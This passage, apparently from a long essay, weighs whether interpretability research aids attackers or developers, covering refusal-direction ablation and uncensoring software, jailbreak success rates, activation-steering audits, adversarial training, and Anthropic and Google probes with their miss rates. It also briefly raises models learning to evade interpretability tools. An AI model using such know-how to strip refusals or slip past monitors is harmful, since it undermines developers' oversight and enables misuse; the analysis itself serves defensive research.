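An attacker might still prefer the edit if it left them with a better model. Arditi and colleagues found that most test scores stayed within the margin of error after the edit. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, where the largest model in each family lost between 1 and 3.5 points. They suspect these scores fell because the questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss. An earlier study found the same drop after fine-tuning.

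Careless fine-tuning can damage a model more than that. When Hossain and colleagues lifted their 10% limit, some models scored as more harmful but lost so much ability that they might be of little practical use. But the attacks still worked with the limit in place. An attacker who tries several settings and keeps the best result can avoid most of the damage.

The edit has side effects that ordinary tests can miss. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) had models predict each week whether 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall, for a total of 21,600 decisions over 18 weeks. Removing the refusal direction changed how the models decided, even though nothing in the task called for a refusal. It made a version of Google's Gemma less confident and a version of Alibaba's Qwen more confident. The edited models were not necessarily worse at the task, but an attacker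 who plans to let one act on its own would be getting a model that decides differently from the original. The same may be true of fine-tuning. None of these studies compared the side effects of the two methods on the same model, so the claim that interpretability gives attackers a cleaner result remains unproven.

### The skill barrier

The better argument that interpretability helps attackers is that it reduces the skill they need. At first the edit was no easier than fine-tuning, because it required a working knowledge of model internals. In November 2025, new software reduced the job to a single command.

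10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) tracks "uncensored" models shared on Hugging Face, meaning models whose refusals someone has deliberately removed. About 89 new ones appeared each month in the 22 months before the software came out, and about 338 each month in the four and a half months after. The number of people or groups who had made at least one rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. Those who used the new software were also more likely to make a second model than those who used fine-tuning.

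This looks like a clear case of an interpretability result reaching people who could not have used the original paper, because somebody packaged it as software. The software extends the Goldilocks zone described earlier to people with almost no technical skill.

The counts are approximate, though, because 10a Labs found the models by searching for keywords and had another AI model sort them. The software also accounts for only a little over half of the new models. The rest come to around 150 a month, which is already well above the old average, so something else also raised the number. The counts also don't show how many of the models' makers mean harm.

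It is also unclear whether more uncensored models lead to more misuse. 10a Labs found 1,643 programs on the code-sharing site GitHub that use such models, and classed a quarter of them as explicitly malicious, such as those built for fraud or for writing malware. New programs of this kind began to appear much faster in mid-2025, several months before the editing software existed. 10a Labs connects the growth with how easy it had become to install a model on an ordinary computer. Its data stop in March 2026, so a later effect of the software could still appear.

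The effect might be small because a person who wants an uncensored model doesn't have to make one. By November 2025, nearly 2,000 were already available, and other users had repackaged many of them to run on home computers. Most would-be misusers never have to choose between the edit and fine-tuning, because the person who made the model already chose. The software perhaps adds speed, since an uncensored version of a newly released model may appear sooner.

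A thief with private weights won't find an edited version of that model published by someone else. But a group that can break into a frontier developer and steal terabytes of data can almost certainly fine-tune a model too. The edit would make a real difference only to someone who has the weights of an unedited model and no machine-learning skill. That could be a buyer of stolen weights or an employee who copied them, though either could presumably hire help.

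Arditi and colleagues wrote that their method "marginally lowers the bar" for removing refusals from open models. This seems right for attackers who can already fine-tune a model, and may even overstate their gain. For everyone else, the claim was probably right about the paper but understated the effect of the software that followed.

### Finding inputs for the deployed system

Fine-tuning changes only the attacker's copy of the model, so it isn't an option when the target is the developer's own service. The alternative to interpretability is then plain search, in which the attacker tries inputs and keeps whatever works.

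Barez and colleagues argue that if researchers publish the internal mechanism by which a model refuses dangerous requests, an attacker with access to the model could write requests that don't trigger it. The argument is plausible, but they support it with an example and cite no experiment.

An attacker can use the weights to improve the search even without any such understanding. Arditi and colleagues list success rates for several kinds of jailbreak on the 159 harmful requests mentioned above. One method uses only the model's outputs. Another uses the weights to calculate which small changes to an input would make a harmful answer more likely, without explaining why.

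| Model | Search on outputs only | Search that uses the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 7.5% | 34.5% |
| Llama-2 70B | 7.5% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 58.0% | 79.5% |
| Qwen 14B | 51.5% | 83.5% |

These models are old, and the two methods differ in other ways, so the gap isn't due only to having the weights. Still, an attacker with the weights can already use the search in the right-hand column, which succeeds on a third of requests to one family of models and four-fifths of requests to the other. Interpretability helps that attacker only if it works better than this search.

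Arditi and colleagues included their own edit in the same comparison. With the default instructions in place, it matched the weight-guided search on the Qwen models and did worse on the Llama-2 models. This doesn't show whether interpretability helps attackers find inputs, because the edit changes the model and leaves the input alone. A fair test, which Arditi and colleagues did not run, would give two groups the same copy of the model and the same computing budget, let only one group use interpretability, and count the inputs each group found.

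The researchers did look at why one jailbreak works. Adding a string of text, found by search, to the end of harmful requests made a small Qwen model with 1.8 billion weights answer them. The researchers ran 128 harmful requests alone, with the string, and with random text of the same length. Random text made little difference to how strongly the refusal direction appeared in the model's activations. With the jailbreak string, the direction was much weaker, and the activations looked almost like those for harmless requests. The parts of the model that normally responded to the harmful words had shifted most of their attention to the string.

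Here the search came before the explanation. Knowing what a successful input changes inside the model might or might not help an attacker find the next one faster. Arditi and colleagues examined one string on one model and say that they have not fully explained the mechanism. Other researchers earlier found that such strings hardly affected a model's internal representation of harm. The two findings may be compatible if recognising harm and refusing to help with it are separate steps, but they don't give an attacker a reliable guide to the mechanism.

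An account of a model's internals may also hold for only some inputs. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced how three small models work out who receives something in a sentence about two people. Even for this simple task, the mechanism changed with the wording, depending on the order of the names in one model and on smaller details of phrasing in another. The study did not examine refusals, but if refusal varies similarly, an attacker who understands how a model rejects one phrasing could still be wrong about the next. Plain search avoids this problem because it tests every input directly.

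An attacker usually needs only one input that works, and search finds many on weakly defended models. Interpretability is more likely to help where search keeps failing, such as on a model that its developer has trained against thousands of known jailbreaks. A hint about what kind of harmful request the model doesn't recognise as harmful might then save the attacker a lot of effort. The models in these experiments were too easy to break to test this.

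## What reading internals adds for the developer

A developer can do anything to its model that an attacker with the weights can do to a copy. It can also change the version that users reach and monitor what they send. Interpretability could help the developer find weak refusals before release, strengthen them through training, or catch misuse as it happens. As with attackers, its value depends on how much it improves on methods that don't read internals. A developer can already test the model with harmful prompts, fine-tune it on better answers, and have a second model read the conversations.

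### Testing a model by altering it

Before release, testers normally send a model harmful requests, disguised in as many ways as they can think of. Finding no jailbreak proves little, because there are more possible strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes altering the model itself to see what it then outputs. The idea comes from structural engineering, where a building has to withstand loads several times heavier than any it should ever carry.

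The researchers started from a small open model, Meta's Llama-3 8B, and used eight different methods to make it forget hazardous biology. They saved versions along the way and added one that another group had published, for a total of 65 models. They then ran five attacks that change only the input and six that change the activations or the weights, and used a multiple-choice biology test to measure how much of the lost knowledge each attack brought back.

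On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best input attack. The UK government's AI Security Institute then supplied an attack that most of the team had never seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. So a developer that fine-tunes its own model and recovers little has some reason to expect that users won't recover much with clever prompts.

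If fine-tuning recovers much of the knowledge, the result is harder to interpret. After one of the eight methods, the model scored 26% on the biology test, about what guessing would give. The best input attack raised that to 28%, and the best tampering attack raised it to 66%, close to the original model's 70%. The knowledge was still in the weights, but the input attacks recovered very little of it. A company might accept this result if it keeps the weights private, but it shouldn't if it is about to publish them, because it can't repair the copies afterwards.

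Some tampering attacks also helped to predict which models would do badly against input attacks. When Che and colleagues added tampering results to a statistical prediction of the worst input attack, the correlation between prediction and outcome rose modestly, from 0.77 to 0.83. The useful tampering attacks included disturbing the activations, deleting some of the weights and fine-tuning on harmless text, but only the last two clearly kept their predictive value against the Institute's attack. Neither requires anyone to understand the model, so the study is better evidence for testing with white-box access than for interpretability.

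All 65 models were also derived from the same small model. In a second experiment, the team attacked nine models, eight of which other researchers had trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning again tended to do more damage than input attacks, but nine models were too few to show whether the damage from one predicts the damage from the other.

### Auditing eight models through their activations

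An audit can make more use of what researchers know about internals. In *Breaking Bad*, Agarwal, Kaur and colleagues (2026) used two published methods to find a pattern in each model's activations that corresponds to jailbroken behaviour. They strengthened the pattern and counted how many of 100 harmful requests the model then answered. Universal steering changes every layer, while representation engineering changes only the layers that most influence the behaviour.

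| Model | Answered under universal steering | Answered under representation engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 86% | 57% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 91% | 83% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 94% | 76% |
| GPT-oss 120B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 2% | 59% |
| Qwen3 32B | 57% | 82% |
| Phi4 3.8B | 1% | 67% |
| Phi4 14B | 55% | 0% |

The two methods often disagree. An auditor who used only universal steering would have passed the smaller Phi4 model, which answered two-thirds of the requests under the other method. The results were reversed for the larger Phi4. A low score may therefore mean only that the auditor chose the wrong method.

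The same doubt applies to GPT-oss 120B, which Agarwal and colleagues consider robust. It is a mixture-of-experts model, and when Shi and colleagues edited a model of this type, the usual method barely worked until they adapted it. The design can't be the whole explanation, though, because GPT-oss 20B is also a mixture-of-experts model and complied with most requests.

The high scores also call for some caution, because a single model, Grok-4, both generated the requests and graded the replies. It graded one reply as compliant even though the reply advised a would-be counterfeiter to start with a fake bill.

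The audit is most informative about copies of the model whose weights the user has, because altering activations requires the weights. Users of the deployed system don't have them, so the 91% in the table doesn't mean that 91% of ordinary jailbreaks would work. The figure may still be a sign that the model's refusals are fragile. To fix this, the developer would have to work out which requests the model fails to treat as harmful, train on them, and run the audit again. Neither study carried out all of these steps.

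Reading internals could help the developer most by explaining why a jailbreak works. In *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, Swain and Dutta (2026) point out that roughly 99% of a model's features are silent on any given prompt, and that most tools ignore them. Some of these features are irrelevant to the prompt, but others would be active if other features weren't suppressing them. For example, when a user presents a harmful request as fiction, storytelling features may suppress the ones that would normally lead to a refusal.

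One study shortlisted 50 safety features in each of five small open models. For at least 78% of these candidates, switching off that feature alone turned a significant share of refusals into compliance. One feature turned 82.5% of refusals into compliance. When an automated attack reworded refused requests into successful jailbreaks, suppression of the top-ranked features rose two- to fourfold.

A developer that knows this could add training examples that target the suppressed feature, instead of collecting every story that works. But nobody has shown that this beats training on the stories. Barez and colleagues write that it isn't clear whether current methods can deal with the serious failures that behavioural tests miss. For now, a developer with a limited budget would probably learn more about a model's worst-case behaviour by fine-tuning it than by inspecting its features.

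### Training against disturbed activations

In ordinary safety training, developers show the model harmful requests and adjust its weights until it refuses them. This works best for requests that resemble the training examples. If many jailbreaks have a similar effect inside the model, such as weakening the refusal direction, the developer could train against that effect without having to guess every wording.

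One way to do this is to train the model to behave well even when something disturbs its activations in the most damaging way possible. The training looks for the weights θ that achieve

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x, y, δ) ].

Here x is a request, y is the reply the developer wants, and δ is a disturbance added to the activations, whose size ‖δ‖ can't exceed ε. The loss L grows as the model's reply gets further from y, and E is the average over the training examples.

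The computer first holds the weights fixed and searches for the small disturbance that raises the loss most, for instance by making the model answer a request it should refuse. Then it adjusts the weights so that the model refuses despite the disturbance. It repeats both steps many times. The training data also include harmless requests so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything.

The toy model with three activations shows what the limit does. Suppose the model refuses whenever the probe's score, with its multipliers of 2, −1 and 0.5, is above 1. The burglar's question scored 1.8. The most damaging disturbance changes each activation in proportion to its multiplier, in the direction that lowers the score. It lowers the score by about 2.29 times its own size (the square root of 2² + 1² + 0.5²). A disturbance of size 0.3 lowers the score to 1.11, so the model still refuses, but one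 of size 0.4 lowers it to 0.88, and the model answers. If training raises the score for the burglar's question to 2.5, the disturbance has to reach about 0.65 before the model answers. A random disturbance usually does much less harm than the worst one of the same size, so the training has to search for the worst one.

Latent adversarial training, which several groups applied to language models in 2024, follows this approach. Circuit breakers, a related technique from the same year, train the model so that its activations diverge from their normal course when it starts producing harmful content, which prevents it from continuing. Both techniques work on internals, but neither needs a researcher to explain what any feature means.

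Che and colleagues tested both techniques in their biology experiments, with mixed results. Representation rerouting, the technique behind circuit breakers, produced the model described above, whose score input attacks raised only from 26% to 28%. Latent adversarial training helped less. When the team added it to another unlearning method, the best input attack recovered 7 percentage points, compared with 8 without it.

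Neither technique protected a copy of the model against someone who could fine-tune it. With at most 128 examples and 16 training steps, fine-tuning recovered more than 30 percentage points on the biology test for every method that had left the model useful. One other method resisted fine-tuning much better, but the resulting model had difficulty writing fluently.

A repair made in training is part of the weights, so only copies taken afterwards include it. If a few minutes of fine-tuning can remove the repair, it mainly protects the deployed system, where users can't change the weights. Even there, it works only if the developer either sells no fine-tuning service or closely supervises its use.

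### Retraining on text alone

Training can change a model's internal processing without directly targeting its activations. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, fine-tuned models to state the user's intent before replying. For the two open models they tested, the training set had 100 disguised harmful requests and 500 harmless ones, and another AI model wrote the statements of intent.

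The training greatly reduced the success rate of one automated method of rewording requests, from 88% to 19% on Llama-3.1 8B, from 99% to 22% on Qwen-2.5 7B, and from 98% to 40% on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. These rates count only replies that an AI judge gave the maximum harm score of 10. The average score on GPT-4.1-mini was still 6.5, so many of the attacks counted as failures may have produced something harmful. The weakest result was on Qwen, where a different attack still succeeded 49% of the time.

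Yeo and colleagues used internals only to examine the retrained models. They extracted the refusal direction from these models and found that erasing it disabled refusals much less often than it did in the original models. They think this is because the retrained model opens every reply the same way, with a statement of intent, so its activations at that point differ less between harmful and harmless requests and the usual calculation yields a weaker direction.

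However, a stronger intervention still got many harmful requests through. The direction extracted from the original model also still worked when the researchers applied it to the trained version. So the training seems to have made the direction harder to extract without removing the mechanism behind it.

The attacker's forceful intervention lowered the retrained Llama's score on hazardous biology from 70.3% to 60.7%. In the original Llama, erasing the direction had raised the score from 70.7% to 74.3%. The loss would inconvenience an attacker, but it leaves most of the knowledge in place.

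One result is less promising for copies that attackers hold than it seems. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the original Llama complied 71% of the time and the retrained one 0%, but the researchers had mixed ten safety examples into the attacker's training data. A company that sells fine-tuning can require those examples, while a thief will leave them out.

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, researchers in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* that AI agents could do this kind of retraining with little human help. They gave the agents ten known failures to reduce, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks. The agents proposed training methods and data, and tried to improve several safety benchmarks at once without making the model much less capable.

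The best methods reduced the failures significantly. The improvement held on a benchmark withheld from the agents, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Starting the agents off with ideas from human researchers didn't help. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had already reported that an automated agent could reduce sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak through fine-tuning.

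Neither result should count as a success for interpretability. Chen and colleagues describe the agents' proposals as training methods and data, and in their abstract they credit none of the gains to reading activations. They also chose failures that public benchmarks already measure, where reading internals adds least. If a test reliably shows that a model flatters its users, the developer can train until the score improves without knowing how the model represents flattery. Reading internals might help more with failures that the benchmarks miss, or with checking whether training removed a problem or only hid it from the test. Anthropic acknowledges that the audits are only proxies for misbehaviour in real use, and that the researchers didn't test whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks.

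Text-based training may therefore be all a developer needs for a well-understood failure. It is still unclear whether training on activations would do better with the same data and computing budget, because none of these studies compared the two directly.

### Probes and the problem of false alarms

Once a model is deployed, the developer can run a probe on live traffic to watch for misuse. If the probe's score passes a set threshold, the developer can stop the reply or send the conversation for further review.

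A probe adds very little computation, because the model already computes the activations it reads. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe reading every layer of a model with 27 billion weights needs about 377,000 calculations per token. Running a separate model with 4 billion weights over the same text takes about 8 billion calculations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many.

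Accuracy is harder to achieve because very few users are attackers. Suppose a service receives 10 million queries a day and 100 of them are harmful. A probe that detects 99% of harmful queries catches 99 of them. If it also flags 0.1% of harmless queries, it raises about 10,000 false alarms a day. Only about 1% of its flags are correct, even though both error rates are low. A developer that refused every flagged query would refuse about 100 harmless queries for each harmful one.

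A second check can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose the developer sends the flagged queries to a slower, more careful classifier that clears 99% of the false alarms and confirms 95% of the real cases. That leaves about 100 false alarms and 94 catches. The slower classifier is practical because it processes only about 10,000 queries a day instead of 10 million, but it misses five of the 99 attackers flagged by the first check.

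### What the probes at Anthropic and Google achieve

Anthropic's system has two stages. A probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and sends suspicious exchanges to a separate classifier, and the final score combines the two. When the company ran the system on real traffic in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of queries to the classifier. The whole system flagged 0.05% of all queries for refusal, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version. At 10 million queries a day, that would be 5,000 refusals. The 0.05% includes justified refusals, so the share of wrongly refused queries is somewhat lower.

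The system used 3.5% as much extra computing as the previous generation of classifiers, and about an eighth as much as a similar two-stage system without a probe.

The evidence that the probe also makes the system harder to break is weaker. Hired testers made about 198,000 attempts on the system with the probe and found one serious vulnerability. None of them found a jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight weapons-related questions they were given. The two-stage system without a probe had five serious vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up between one and two, so finding one is hardly an improvement. The system with the probe also flagged slightly more traffic, 0.050% compared with 0.036%.

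A test on about 7,000 stored jailbreak attempts gives stronger evidence for the probe. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe alone did almost as well as a classifier built from one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models. The two together did much better than either alone, because they tended to make different mistakes. Some information about harmful intent therefore seems to be easier to read in the activations than in the text.

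Google researchers Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) reported errors in more detail in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They tested probes that look for requests for help with cyberattacks, and compared them with language models that read the same requests and judge whether they are harmful. The table gives the results for the probe they selected for further work and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the most accurate of the language models.

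| Test | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short requests | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless questions about security | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Missed attacks in short requests | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks inside very long inputs | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks spread over several messages | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed attacks using known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
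| Missed attacks that another AI model had disguised | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Overall weighted error | 2.6% | 2.0% |

The overall figure weights false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks, for the reason the example above illustrates. Kramár and colleagues' main results put Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro slightly ahead of their best probe, although they write at one point that the probe outperforms all the language models. The uncertainty is wide enough that it's fairer to call them comparable. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. When the researchers used Flash for the 8% of requests where the probe's result was least certain, the combination had a lower error than either one alone, though again with wide uncertainty.

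These rates are much worse than those in the worked example. With 10 million ordinary requests a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.7% would mean 70,000 false flags. The probe would catch about 91 of 100 attackers who asked plainly, but only about 58 if they all used another model to disguise their requests.

A simple probe that averages its score over the whole text missed 99% of the attacks in long inputs, which could run to about a million tokens, because one harmful request hardly affects the average. The researchers redesigned the probe to look for the highest-scoring short stretch of text, which cut the misses to 3% without any training on long inputs. But they say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

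Google has since put probes into Gemini. They protect the deployed system but not a copy in an attacker's hands, because the attacker can run it without them. Text classifiers can do the same job about as accurately, but a developer may not be willing to pay to run them on every query. An earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers added 23% to the computing needed to serve the model.

Probes are therefore the clearest case so far of reading internals benefiting the developer. The developer needs access to the activations and a good collection of labelled conversations, but not a correct explanation of how the model works. Published research still helped, since one of the designs Google's team tested and tried to improve on came from work Anthropic researchers published in 2025.

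## Is partial understanding worth more to attackers?

Nobody fully understands a large language model, so attackers and developers both rely on partial findings, such as a refusal direction or a few labelled features. These findings might be worth more to the developer, which can inspect and change every model it serves, or to an attacker, who needs to find only one weakness.

### The argument for defense

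Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, argues in *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability* that many forms of interpretability favour defenders. He borrows the idea from biosecurity. Scientists who make a virus more dangerous in order to design a vaccine are certain to create the danger, while the vaccine may fail or arrive late. But a vaccine against a family of viruses protects people without giving a terrorist anything new.

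Hobbhahn, though, uses "defender" to mean someone working on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. The harm he wants to avoid is faster progress in AI capabilities, so his premises need checking again before anyone applies them to jailbreaks and stolen weights.

Hobbhahn argues that a good general interpretability tool helps alignment immediately. If it reveals that a model is dangerous, people can switch the model off, whereas a company that wants a better model still has to turn the insight into an improvement. This reasoning applies poorly to attacks on models. An attacker who finds a gap in a model's refusals can use it the same day, while the developer has to design a repair, check that it doesn't break anything else, and release it. The developer can respond as quickly only when it can do something simpler, such as block a type of request. Hobbhahn also limits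 his claim to general methods. He thinks that understanding one specific phenomenon very well might give defenders almost no advantage, and the refusal direction seems to be such a phenomenon.

Another premise is that interpretability doesn't require anyone to build a new capability first. This is mostly true, because labelling a model's features doesn't make the model more dangerous. But researchers often have to exploit a weakness to show that it is real, and others can then copy the attack.

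Hobbhahn adds that researchers can use the tools during training, before deployment. This also gives defenders an advantage over attackers, because the developer can study the model for months before any attacker has a copy, unless someone steals it unfinished. The advantage is largest if the developer uses those months to fix what it finds, and it matters most for open-weight models, which the developer can't repair after release.

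The tools' generality, which Hobbhahn also counts in their favour, helps both sides. A method that finds weak refusals in any model is useful to anyone who has a model's weights. But the developer always has the weights, while an attacker only sometimes does. This is probably the best reason to expect developers to gain more on average, though it isn't one of Hobbhahn's premises. It no longer applies once the weights are public or stolen.

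Hobbhahn thinks that understanding is roughly necessary for alignment but not for capabilities, since a company can try a change and see whether the model's score improves. An attacker can similarly try an input and see whether the model complies, so attackers do seem to need understanding less than developers do. However, a developer that needs a nearly complete account of its model may get very little from a small part of one.

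A commenter on Hobbhahn's post raised a different objection, that a model trained on the internet could learn about published tools and how to evade them. Barez and colleagues also warn that capable models may learn to encode information in ways that resist analysis. If they are right, the developer's tools could become less reliable even if no human attacker learns anything from them.

### The argument for offense

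The opposing argument starts from the old observation in computer security that an attacker needs one successful exploit, while a defender must guard against all of them. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) repeats this observation for AI. Understanding a small part of a model could then be enough for an attacker, if that part contains a usable weakness.

Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, gives an example in which a far superior defender can still lose. A defending AI finds and fixes a million likely weaknesses or attack methods, while an attacking AI finds only a thousand. If even one of the thousand is missing from the million, the attacker can get in. If the defender has covered 99.9% of what there is to find, and the attacker's thousand are a random sample, the chance that the defender has covered them all is 0.999^1000,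 or about 37%.

Lohn also explains how the attacker in this example could fail. The superior AI might find everything the inferior one finds and more, leaving the attacker with nothing to exploit. An attack may also require several weaknesses, and each failed attempt can expose the attacker's methods. With language models, one jailbreak may deliver only part of what the attacker wants, as with the one serious vulnerability that testers found in Anthropic's system that uses a probe.

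There is also some experimental evidence against a general advantage for attackers. In cybersecurity contests, AI agents tried to break into each other's computer systems while protecting their own. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports no statistically significant difference between how often agents defended successfully and how often they gained initial access, when a defence counted only if it kept the service running. But this doesn't show that the two were equally easy, and the agents were attacking ordinary software rather than a model's refusals.

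The argument's next premise is that an attacker can check a weakness by trying it, but a developer can't test for safety in the same way. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, points out that observation can show that a system is insecure but can never show that an arbitrary system is secure. After a thousand failed jailbreaks, the next one may still work. Herley adds that nobody can refute a claim that a safeguard is necessary, because a system without it may avoid trouble for years and still be insecure. A developer could therefore keep paying for an interpretability tool that contributes nothing.

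Repeated attempts on a deployed system can get an attacker's account banned or reveal the method, and an attack that works on the attacker's own copy of the model may not work on the deployed system. Mathematical proof can establish some security claims that observation can't, though so far only very narrow ones.

### False confidence

The remaining premise is that an attacker who relies on a wrong explanation has one failed attempt, while a developer who does so can end up releasing an unsafe model. Barez and colleagues describe false confidence as perhaps the most insidious risk of interpretability. In a hypothetical example, a team examines 30% of a model's computations, finds no mechanism for deception, and concludes that there is none, although the mechanism could be in the other 70%. In another, a team checks the 1,000 features most relevant to malicious behaviour and misses one that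 contributes to deception but has a harmless-looking label.

Even the parts that a team has examined may be misleading. Many explanations come from a stand-in network, such as a sparse autoencoder, trained to imitate part of the model in terms that people can read. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (September 2026), Ladner and Althoff tested whether such explanations stay the same when a prompt is reworded. In their example, an auditor sees features for growing a pathogen and blocks the request. After a small rewording, the strongest features concern workplace culture, and the auditor allows the request.

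Ladner and Althoff compared the 20 strongest features before and after rewording a sentence in five small open models. They measured overlap as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either. When they replaced a single word with a synonym, the average overlap was between 0.37 and 0.79, depending on the model and the stand-in, so roughly 11 to 18 of the 20 features stayed on the list. When another model rephrased the whole sentence, the overlap fell to between 0.13 and 0.54, or roughly 5 to 14 features.

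Some of the changes in features may have been accurate, because GPT-2, the oldest of the five models, changed its own prediction of the next token in 21% of the single-synonym cases. To separate the stand-ins' errors from changes in the model itself, Ladner and Althoff calculated a guaranteed limit on how far each stand-in could differ from the model under a defined set of rewordings. Retraining one GPT-2 stand-in reduced this limit by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the 20 strongest features could be proven to survive the rewordings. Each guarantee covers a single layer, and Ladner and Althoff could not yet combine them into a guarantee for the whole model.

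Explanations can also pass several standard tests and still be wrong. Quirke (2026) studied how three small models handle simple tasks, such as adding clock times, in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*. One component of a Qwen model looked responsible for choosing the operation. Removing it damaged the answers, its activations contained readable information about the task, and restoring them repaired most of the damage. But copying its activations from an addition problem into a subtraction problem did not make the model add. The copy moved the model towards the addition problem's answer, but a control that copied activations from a problem with the same operation had a slightly larger effect. An auditor who stopped after the first three tests would have misunderstood what the component did.

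These results mainly cast doubt on audits that conclude a model is safe. A developer that uses an unreliable explanation to look for weaknesses is in much the same position as an attacker, because a wrong lead wastes only a test. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers state how much of the model they examined and combine their analysis with behavioural tests. The probes that developers run on live traffic are less affected, because they read the activations directly and developers can measure the probes' errors on labelled examples.

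A wrong explanation can waste a lot of an attacker's computing time. Barez and colleagues note that training one advanced type of stand-in for a model with 9 billion weights can take thousands of hours on a graphics processor. An attacker could do all of that training and still end up with a wrong explanation.

Both arguments rely on the fact that attackers can test their ideas. Hobbhahn's argument is that this leaves them little need for understanding, while the argument for offense is that it lets them benefit from understanding too unreliable for a developer to trust. Suppose that one of 10,000 possible approaches defeats a model. An attacker trying them at random needs about 5,000 attempts on average. Now suppose an interpretability result points to 100 approaches, with a one in five chance that the working one is among them. If the attacker tries those 100 first, the average falls to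 about 4,050, a saving of almost a fifth, even though the result is usually wrong. But if a random search succeeds within ten attempts, as it might on a weakly defended model, the result can save only a few attempts.

### When several defences have to fail

A developer doesn't have to make any single defence perfect if an attacker must get past several of them at once. Suppose that each of n defences fails against a given attempt with probability p, independently of the others. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, gives the chance that at least one of N attempts gets through all of them as

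L = 1 − (1 − p^n)^N.

If an attempt has a 10% chance of getting past each defence (p = 0.1) and the service has three defences, such as the model's refusals, a probe and a text classifier, one attempt in 1,000 gets through. An attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts then has a 63% chance of at least one success. With six such defences, the chance falls to about 0.1%, because the attacker needs ten times as many attempts to offset each extra defence.

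Adding defences helps less if the attacker can learn to beat each one separately. In Lohn's version of this case, a defence stays broken for the attacker once they have found a way past it. Beating them all takes an average of n × (1 − p)/p failed attempts, where n is the number of defences and p is the chance that an attempt beats the one being attacked. At p = 0.1, that is 27 failures for three defences and 54 for six, so doubling the number of defences only doubles the work.

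An attacker with a copy of the model can do some of this learning in private. If they find inputs that reliably defeat the model's refusals, and those inputs transfer to the deployed system, only the probe and the classifier remain to stop them. Their chance of success per attempt rises from one in 1,000 to one in 100. That is a large gain from partial knowledge of the model, but it doesn't defeat the whole system, because the attacker can't practise against the probe or the classifier without copies of them.

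Learning on the deployed system is riskier, because every attempt gives the developer another chance to notice. Lohn considers 15 defences that each take about 20 attempts to break, with a 5% chance of detection on each attempt. Even with 100,000 attackers, the chance that any of them gets through undetected is below 5%.

A developer would struggle to build 15 such defences for a chatbot, though. If each wrongly blocked 0.1% of harmless queries, together they could block about 1.5%, or 150,000 a day on a service that gets 10 million. Customers won't accept a service that fails as often as an attacker's tools can. The defences also have to fail independently, and wording that disguises harmful intent well enough to avoid a refusal may well also get past a probe that reads the same feature. Anthropic's combination of a probe and a text classifier worked well partly because the two made different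 mistakes.

None of this protects a held copy, where the attacker has only to overcome what is in the weights.

### If both sides understand 1% of the model

Suppose a model has 1,000 weaknesses, any one of which is enough for an attack, and that understanding 1% of the model means finding 1% of its weaknesses. If an attacker and the developer each understand 1%, each finds 10 weaknesses. If their discoveries are unrelated and the developer repairs everything it finds, it will probably repair none of the attacker's 10, and the attacker will keep 9.9 on average.

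As in the software model in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, the number of flaws the attacker can exploit falls once both sides find more than half of them. But if an attack needs only one flaw, this drop doesn't help the developer much until the number is close to zero.

| Share of weaknesses each side finds | Average number only the attacker knows | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
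| 1% | 9.9 | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 250 | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 9.9 | Over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 1.0 | 63% |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 100% | 0 | 0% |

Suppose attackers and defenders find weaknesses independently, and defenders fix every weakness they find. An attacker then has as many weaknesses left to exploit when both sides find 99% of them as when both find 1%. On these assumptions, partial understanding favours the attacker until it is almost complete.

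This result depends mostly on the assumption that the discoveries are unrelated. If the developer also finds nine out of every ten weaknesses that the attacker finds, the attacker in the 1% case keeps only one on average. If the developer finds all of the attacker's weaknesses, the attacker keeps none, even though the developer still doesn't know about 990 others.

Attackers and defenders seem likely to find some of the same features, because both will tend to find whatever is easiest to see with the available tools. The refusal direction is a tiny part of what a model contains, yet researchers found it in 13 models by the same method. Studying the same obvious features as everyone else may therefore be quite useful for a developer, provided it acts on them before release.

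### If both sides understand everything

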